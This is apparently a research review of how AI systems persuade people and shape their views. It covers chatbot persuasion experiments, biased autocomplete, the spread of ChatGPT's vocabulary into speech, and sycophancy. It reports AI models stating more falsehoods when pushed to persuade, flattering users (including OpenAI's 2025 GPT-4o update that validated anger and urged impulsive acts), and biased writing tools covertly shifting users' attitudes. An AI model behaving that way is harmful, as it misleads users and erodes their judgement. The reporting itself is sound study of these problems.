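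Speed seems to explain most of the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers therefore made some of the models wait about as long as a debater and keep their messages about as short. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). Participants who talked with the slowed AI rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood fell only about half as much.

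This explanation also limits how far the result extends. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A person speaking at an ordinary pace says more than 200 words in the time a debater needed to type 54, so a doorstep canvasser is at much less of a disadvantage. The persuaders were also strangers to their partners, and people may listen differently to a friend or a doctor.

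### How long the change lasts

A month after the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Rand gave The Star a slightly higher figure for Britain, around half, and said that a third remained in the United States. A third of 3.9 points is 1.3 points, which is still more than the immediate effect of the advertisements in Waldron's comparison.

In the longest follow-up, from the contest with debaters and canvassers, most of the effect of a single conversation had worn off within a year. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

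Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and some may have changed their ratings to please the researchers. Few would remember to do so again ten months later, so the small effect that remained then suggests that some of the change in opinion was real.

These figures all come from survey experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the persuasion had little effect, although a single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD.

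### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to vote, give money or turn up, so a higher rating on an opinion scale is useful to them only if it leads to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured actions directly in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with a model that either argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or discussed a neutral topic. The researchers counted participants as signing only if they then said they were willing to sign, went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and submitted the form.

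The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Effects on other actions were often smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the petition's sponsor an extra £0.08 from a bonus payment. They also clicked a screen about two more times, out of a maximum of 100, to earn the sponsor more money. The effect on clicking depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

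The researchers found little relationship between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. The facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst of the eight at getting people to sign it, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

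These correlations are imprecise because they are estimated from only 15 conditions and eight strategies. By a standard calculation, the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. All eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, so there was little variation in signing to predict from opinions. The experiments give no support for using either opinions or actions as a stand-in for the other, but they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

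Opinion shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Someone who rates nuclear disarmament at 95 out of 100 can move almost no higher on the scale but may never have signed a petition, and a seven-minute conversation that ends with a link may be enough to get them to sign.

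A study that measures only opinions can therefore underestimate or overestimate the practical effect of persuasion. It may miss most of the effect on existing supporters, who could matter more to a campaign than converts. It may also overstate the importance of a shift among opponents, who may rate a policy ten points higher and still do nothing about it. Comparisons between methods are especially likely to mislead. A campaign that looked only at opinions would choose the facts-and-evidence prompt and collect fewer signatures than it would have with any of the other seven strategies. Most of the findings above, including the small benefit of personalisation, concern opinions, and researchers would have to test them again on behaviour.

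In one such test, part of the contest with professionals, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI was instructed to describe what a donation achieves, which is also information, but about the action rather than the issue. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

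### Accuracy and persuasion

If facts change people's opinions, it matters whether they are true. In the *Science* experiments, a model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Accuracy fell in several of the conditions that raised persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its accuracy was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Among open models, choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

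The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the research, and its *How do AI models persuade?* suggests one possible explanation. A model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start to produce weaker material. On this account, the falsehoods result from the number of facts requested and don't themselves make the model more persuasive. One part of the experiment supports this. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. That rise is small, though, so the test would easily miss a modest benefit from lying.

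Accuracy and persuasion do not always conflict. Among the open models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by almost five percentage points without any clear effect on persuasion. A developer could therefore improve accuracy without making the model less convincing, but one who selected only for persuasion would have no reason to look for errors.

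### Is persuasion by facts harmless?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford treats the experiments as good news. He argues that the chatbots persuaded people with evidence and argument, as people have always persuaded one another, and not with a secret technique for controlling them. Psychological tricks did worse than facts, and knowing personal details helped little. He points out that books can also be full of lies, and people have long lived with books. In his view, if chatbots became unreliable, users would learn to distrust them, and whoever had the truth on their side would keep an advantage. Voters in a campaign would also hear from the other side.

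This argument works well for beliefs that are plainly false. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and followed up two months later. Conversation suits this task because believers often have particular evidence in mind, such as a photograph or an odd detail in an official report, and a chatbot can respond to the evidence each person raises. Waldron describes a later experiment in which the arguments worked even on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so deference to AI cannot be the whole explanation.

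But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The election experiments point to the same problem on questions where neither side is simply false. Chatbots moved some voters towards Harris and others towards Trump, depending on the chatbots' instructions. Whichever candidate was better, some voters moved towards the worse one after hearing a case built on evidence.

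A case can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is true, as Rand points out in Waldron's article. The tram assistant could easily do this by giving ten correct figures on passenger numbers and never mentioning the cost of construction. Errors can also favour one side without anyone intending it. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Two political scientists quoted in Nature Asia note that this happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In a *Science* commentary quoted by Science News, the political scientist Lisa Argyle calls such persuasive fabrications a "fundamental threat" to the legitimacy of democratic government.

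Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can tell when a chatbot is wrong, since Stafford expects their distrust to limit the damage. The most direct evidence comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers, and it is discouraging. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were associated as strongly as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally with changes of opinion.

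Stafford's expectation is about the longer run, which a 14-minute conversation can't test. Users might come to distrust chatbots after journalists expose their errors, or after acting on bad advice. This kind of learning works best for claims with visible consequences, such as directions, where users soon notice a mistake. Someone who accepts a false figure about immigration may never discover the error.

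Whether the conversation helps or harms a voter also depends on what it replaces. Campaign leaflets and television advertisements are selective too. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. A voter who talks to an accurate chatbot that argues for one side may end up better informed than if they had watched an attack advertisement, but worse informed than if they had read a newspaper that reports both sides.

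## Suggested wording in writing tools, and changes in language

A chatbot that argues for a tram line has to give reasons, which a resident can dispute, but autocomplete can influence the resident's opinion without making an argument. Suppose the resident types "I think the tram" in a letter to the council, and autocomplete suggests "would help older people get to the hospital" in grey text. The resident can press tab to accept the phrase or keep typing to dismiss it. The resident had meant to write about cost, but accepts the phrase because it seems true and then writes about a neighbour who can't drive. If polled that evening, the resident might express more support for the tram than before.

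Research on this effect grew out of an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant biased for or against it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say they held the same opinion.

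### How a suggestion gets into an essay

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggested wording comes to influence writers' opinions. They interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar tool to write about social media, replaying each session on screen and pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking.

Suggestions appeared when writers paused, often while they were working out what to say next. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one writer said. Writers then checked whether they agreed with the suggestion, and many kept anything they didn't object to. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Finally, writers changed a few words or added an example from their lives to make the text their own, but they usually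 kept the underlying idea.

Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the tool offered. A suggestion could influence even a writer who rejected it. One writer disliked the tool's praise of social media so much that they began arguing against it point by point.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent time reading its suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, roughly quadrupled the odds that a writer would mention it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words that people typed themselves.

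These ratios probably overstate the tool's influence, because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun. For example, someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the experimental groups largely avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness, while people with the positive one wrote more about connections across the world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

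### Biased suggestions and attitudes

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, that tested the effect of suggested wording on attitudes. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments' designs.

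In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion of testing and answered unrelated questions, which made the study's purpose harder to guess.

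People who had used the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. That is close to an eighth of the scale's four-point range. A nine-minute persuasive conversation had a broadly similar effect in the UK experiments, though the topics and scales differ too much for a precise comparison.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task to measure how far each person's views moved. They also used a newer model, GPT-4, and made its suggestions lean liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant typing "In my view", after which the tool suggested text saying that the death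 penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the tool's position, while the control group's attitudes did not change.

Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect than using the tool. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the biased views into their own writing. Psychologists have several explanations for why this would change people's attitudes. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. They may infer their opinion from their own essay, much as they would infer a stranger's. Or the suggested arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The timing could also matter, since the tool supplied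 arguments just when people were looking for something to say.

Copying text cannot be the whole explanation, because attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. This result is less certain than the main one because these people were not a random group. But people who disagreed with the suggestions had the most reason to refuse them, which would tend to hide a shift rather than create one. The shift may have occurred because suggestions also influence what people write themselves. In the 2023 logs, writers took up suggested topics even in sentences they typed on their own.

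The researchers deliberately biased the tool and measured attitudes only in the short term. The experiments therefore show that a slanted writing tool can shift attitudes, but not how long the shift lasts or how much, if at all, ordinary autocomplete does the same.

### Why warnings did not help

About three quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

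Under the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a warning should have helped. But a writer can know that the tool is biased without knowing what to do with a particular sentence. The suggestion about the Eighth Amendment is a familiar legal argument, and a writer looking for falsehoods might see no reason to reject it. The bias lies mostly in leaving out arguments for the other side. A writer who is warned after the task has also already connected the suggested ideas to their own examples. Nobody has tested these explanations. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better.

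As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI. This doesn't require him to spot any bias, and it keeps AI out of the stage at which Bhat's participants lost their train of thought.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

Millions of people use the same few models, so suggested wording could also change the language they share. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did, and those words soon became more common in scientific abstracts. But authors can paste in ChatGPT's wording without starting to use it themselves, so *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines speech. Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes published up to April 2026 that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation.

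To find out which words ChatGPT favoured, the researchers asked GPT models to polish thousands of abstracts, emails, student essays and other texts. They then compared the odds of finding each word in the edited and original versions:

GPT score = log (odds in edited texts / odds in original texts)

For example, a word found in 1 of 1,000 originals and 20 of 1,000 edited texts would have an odds ratio of about 20 and, using natural logarithms, a score of about 3. A word equally common in both would score 0.

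The researchers then estimated how often podcasters would have said each word if ChatGPT had never appeared. They built a synthetic comparison series, a weighted average of other words with GPT scores near zero. They chose the weights so that the average followed the word's monthly frequency as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the two series moved together for years and then separated, the gap is the estimated effect. Finally, they tested whether the gap changed direction at the release, using data from the following 18 months, when GPT-3.5 dominated the market.

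In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 most favoured words became more common relative to their comparison series and 8 became less common. The evidence was strong enough to show a change for 13 of the words that rose and 2 of those that fell, but not for the other 21. On average, words lower in the ranking rose less, as expected if the model's preferences caused the rise.

"Delve" rose sharply and then fell. The table shows how far its use was above or below the comparison series.

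| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

Speakers' use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, when the press and social media were mocking the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was releasing models that used it less. Speakers may have started to avoid it, or may have come across it less often. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

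The timing supports a causal link with ChatGPT. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release date, the words ChatGPT favours showed no average change. But the study compared words rather than people who did and didn't use ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether a podcaster picked up "meticulous" from a chatbot, an AI-edited article or another podcaster. It also cannot fully rule out some other development that favoured the same words from the same date. ChatGPT may have affected the comparison words too.

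An experiment with 496 native English speakers gives direct evidence that a chatbot can change people's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

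Switching from "cup" to "mug" is not in itself a change of opinion. Yakura and colleagues suggest that associations and ways of thinking could spread in the same way as words, but their data cover only words.

### Writing that sounds alike

Style can reflect more of a person's background than a single word does. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half received suggestions from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to sound American.

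The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then measured how similar the lists were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same task was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing by 0.22 SD, and American writing toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12 SD. These averages come from thousands of pairs of texts by only 118 people, so they are less certain than averages from that many independent pairs would be.

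The change in the emails went beyond subject matter. A simple statistical model correctly identified the country an email came from 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they had them. Guessing "India" every time would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions. Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since the tool reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

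Essays written with suggestions also left out some detail. One Indian participant, writing without suggestions, described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but wrote much of the essay about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

It is much less clear whether the tool changed anyone's preferences. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian participants with suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of those without. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, and 5 of 36 Indian participants with suggestions chose it, compared with 3 of 24 without. These numbers are too small to show a change, and participants may have accepted a suggestion to finish a paid task even if they preferred something else.

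### Opinions that sound stronger than they are

A tool can also misrepresent a writer's opinion without changing it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about their views on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

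A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, but also friendlier and less angry. They also seemed more alike, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers whose own text sounded unusually hesitant gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3.

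Nobody had told the models to exaggerate, and most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a pop-up warning of such distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Generating several drafts and picking the one predicted to sound closest to the writer's own stance cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident, qualities writers had liked. This gives companies that make writing tools a commercial reason to leave the exaggeration in.

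The wording can then affect other people's opinions. In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinion by 1.4 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. For the paragraphs where AI had most changed the impression of the writer, the difference was 2.9 points. People who often read such text might also come to think that most people hold stronger views than they really do. This would be a false descriptive norm, but the experiments did not test whether it happens.

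### Political comments on Reddit

Outside experiments, it is much harder to know who wrote with AI. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examined 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, a large political forum on Reddit. It compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, to allow for seasonal patterns.

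Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, Republicans have tended to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax" when talking about the same tax. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users moved about 0.003 points further left, and comments by conservative-leaning users moved about as far right. Most comments score so close to zero that Wang and colleagues describe even this shift as enough to move a typical comment into the most partisan 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and toxic.

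The partisan shift was concentrated among people who seldom commented. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be. Replies that looked AI-assisted leaned towards the position of the post they answered. Wang and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the reason, since allies often reply to one another and a model that echoes whatever it replies to will strengthen their agreement.

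That explanation depends on identifying AI-assisted comments, and the accuracy of the study's detector is doubtful. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being written by a human, although three quarters of the months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The comments averaged 34 words, which is little text for any detector to judge. The overall shift in wording doesn't depend on the detector, but it could have other causes. The United States held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and in December a congressional committee referred Donald Trump for prosecution. The researchers found no similar shift when they moved the starting date three weeks, six months or a year earlier, which makes the election a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out events in December.

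In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance also made political writing seem more extreme and less angry, which makes the Reddit result more plausible. Both results could occur without anyone's politics changing. Wang and colleagues caution that liberal-leaning users who post more liberal comments have not necessarily become more liberal themselves.

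## Advice on personal conflicts and moral questions

In most of the experiments so far, an assistant pushed people towards a position that researchers had chosen. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the assistant may push them further towards the position they already hold. A woman who describes a row with her sister will probably give her own side, and in a private conversation the sister isn't there to correct it. An answer that begins "you had every right to be upset" can make the woman surer of her account. Wang and colleagues suspected that this kind of sycophancy caused the partisan replies on Reddit.

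Many people now ask AI assistants about personal conflicts and moral questions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of US teenagers and more than 20% of young adults said they turn to chatbots for personal support.

### How ratings produce agreement

Developers can train an assistant to flatter users without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a post-training method that relies on people's ratings, a reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what happens when the people comparing the answers slightly prefer agreement.

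Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up a cold, which is false. Before this training, the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in 80%. Raters who see one answer of each kind choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The usual formula for learning from comparisons turns that preference into a gap in reward:

reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

In an idealised version of the training, each answer's new probability depends on its old probability and its reward:

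new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The odds of agreeing start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. If β is 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5, and the model agrees 27% of the time. If β is 3, training multiplies them by 1.5 three times, and the model agrees 46% of the time, more than double the starting rate, even though the raters' preference is still 60%.

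The same formula reduces agreement when raters prefer the correction. To see how often each case occurs, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model draft several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, much as Hackenburg's team did to make chatbots more persuasive. Agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

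Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings played a part in the best-known case of sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added these ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had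 no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the reaction of a small number of users who had tried the update and seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared the responses of 11 language models with human judgements. The study used requests for advice that professional columnists or people on Reddit had already answered, and posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. It also used statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as one from a student who considered pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

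| Material | Models that backed the user, on average | Humans who did |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 forum posts whose authors the forum judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts | 47% | No comparison |

The paper's most quoted finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points, as the first row of the table shows. The models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did.

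That first row also leaves out most of the answers. The researchers counted only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions, because human checkers could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), this rule excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the requests for advice, and just over two thirds of the human ones. As a share of all answers, explicit approval ranged from 11% to 40% among the models, compared with 12% among humans. Nine of the 11 models still exceeded the human rate.

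The 0% in the second row arises because the researchers kept only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models had to answer either "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", so a model guessing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The 51% alone therefore can't show whether the models favoured the poster or just agreed poorly with the forum. The requests for advice are better evidence, because models and humans answered the same questions and differed widely.

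Flattery is also hard to spot because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. An article from Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues tested models that were available by August 2025, and newer ones may flatter less. For its 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April of that year. It used an automatic classifier to detect signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise or a failure to hold a position when challenged. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those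 about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). After Anthropic changed its training data, the rate in relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. These rates cannot be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues because the definitions and conversations differ too much.

### Two replies to one quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Two of them used dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum, and in every one, forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

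In one dilemma, a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant spends Christmas at his brother's house. The brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The man quietly tells his parents about the pregnancy. His siblings become suspicious when his wife doesn't drink and feels sick, so he tells them too and asks them to keep it quiet. The brother tells his own wife, who cries for the rest of Christmas. The man asks whether he was in the wrong.

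Some participants read a reply that GPT-4o had written without being told to flatter. It told the man that he was not in the wrong, that wanting to share such news was natural, and that he had tried to be considerate. It acknowledged the sister-in-law's distress but attributed it to the unpredictability of emotions. Others read a version rewritten to follow the forum's reasoning. This version said he had been inconsiderate to share the news in his sister-in-law's home so soon after her loss, and could have told his parents privately at a better time. Both replies were about the same events, but the flattering one treated her distress as nobody's fault and so gave him no reason to apologise.

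Participants imagined that the dilemma was their own and wrote a message to the other person involved. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In one of these experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply.

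In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as not inviting a sibling to a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table shows how much people who received flattering replies differed from those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, in points | Willingness to repair, in points |
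|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The messages participants wrote showed the same pattern. About 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

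A warm tone did not change how a flattering reply affected people's judgement of the conflict. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person, rather than an AI, had written it, but a flattering reply influenced them about equally either way. Flattering replies had more influence on people who considered the source objective. In the 2025 preprint, similar shares of participants described the flattering AI (7%) and the critical AI (8%) as objective or unbiased in their comments.

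In the live chat, people also rated the flattering model's answers 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

### Flattery compared with what?

These experiments compare the effects of flattery and criticism. The critical model had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

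It is also unclear how many people in the live chat ought to have apologised. The researchers asked for conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, and had no independent verdict on them. Someone who left out a sibling to keep a party small may not have done anything wrong, but the critical model would have told them they had. A person in that position who talked to the flattering model might have ended up with the better judgement. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

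In a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the study's experiments establish a causal link but questions its comparison with human responses. In extracts printed in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent how people respond to one another in ordinary life, where people also flatter each other. Making assistants less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and harder to use.

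Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single comparison is ideal, because people treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared assistants' judgements with those of strangers who had no stake in the conflict, because many users expect such impartiality from AI. Their results also held with paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They left open how assistants would compare with friends and relatives.

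Meng's objection weakens the claim that assistants flatter more than humans do, since a sister's best friend might well have told her that she was right. It matters less for the experiments, in which researchers randomly assigned people to flattery or criticism. A friend's flattery is also more limited than an assistant's, because the friend may know the other person and has to live with the consequences if the quarrel gets worse.

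Ibrahim and colleagues added the missing neutral comparison. Their neutral assistant drafted each reply without being told to take a side, and a second step removed any approving language. The three-week study had 1,364 American participants. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest had none. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where automatic approval could do harm.

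Using the sycophantic assistant rather than the neutral one had small effects. At the end, people who had used the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the margin had shrunk by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

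In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with the sycophantic assistant than after one with the neutral assistant. This makes it more likely that criticism explains part of the gap in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but doesn't prove it, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right or being ready to apologise.

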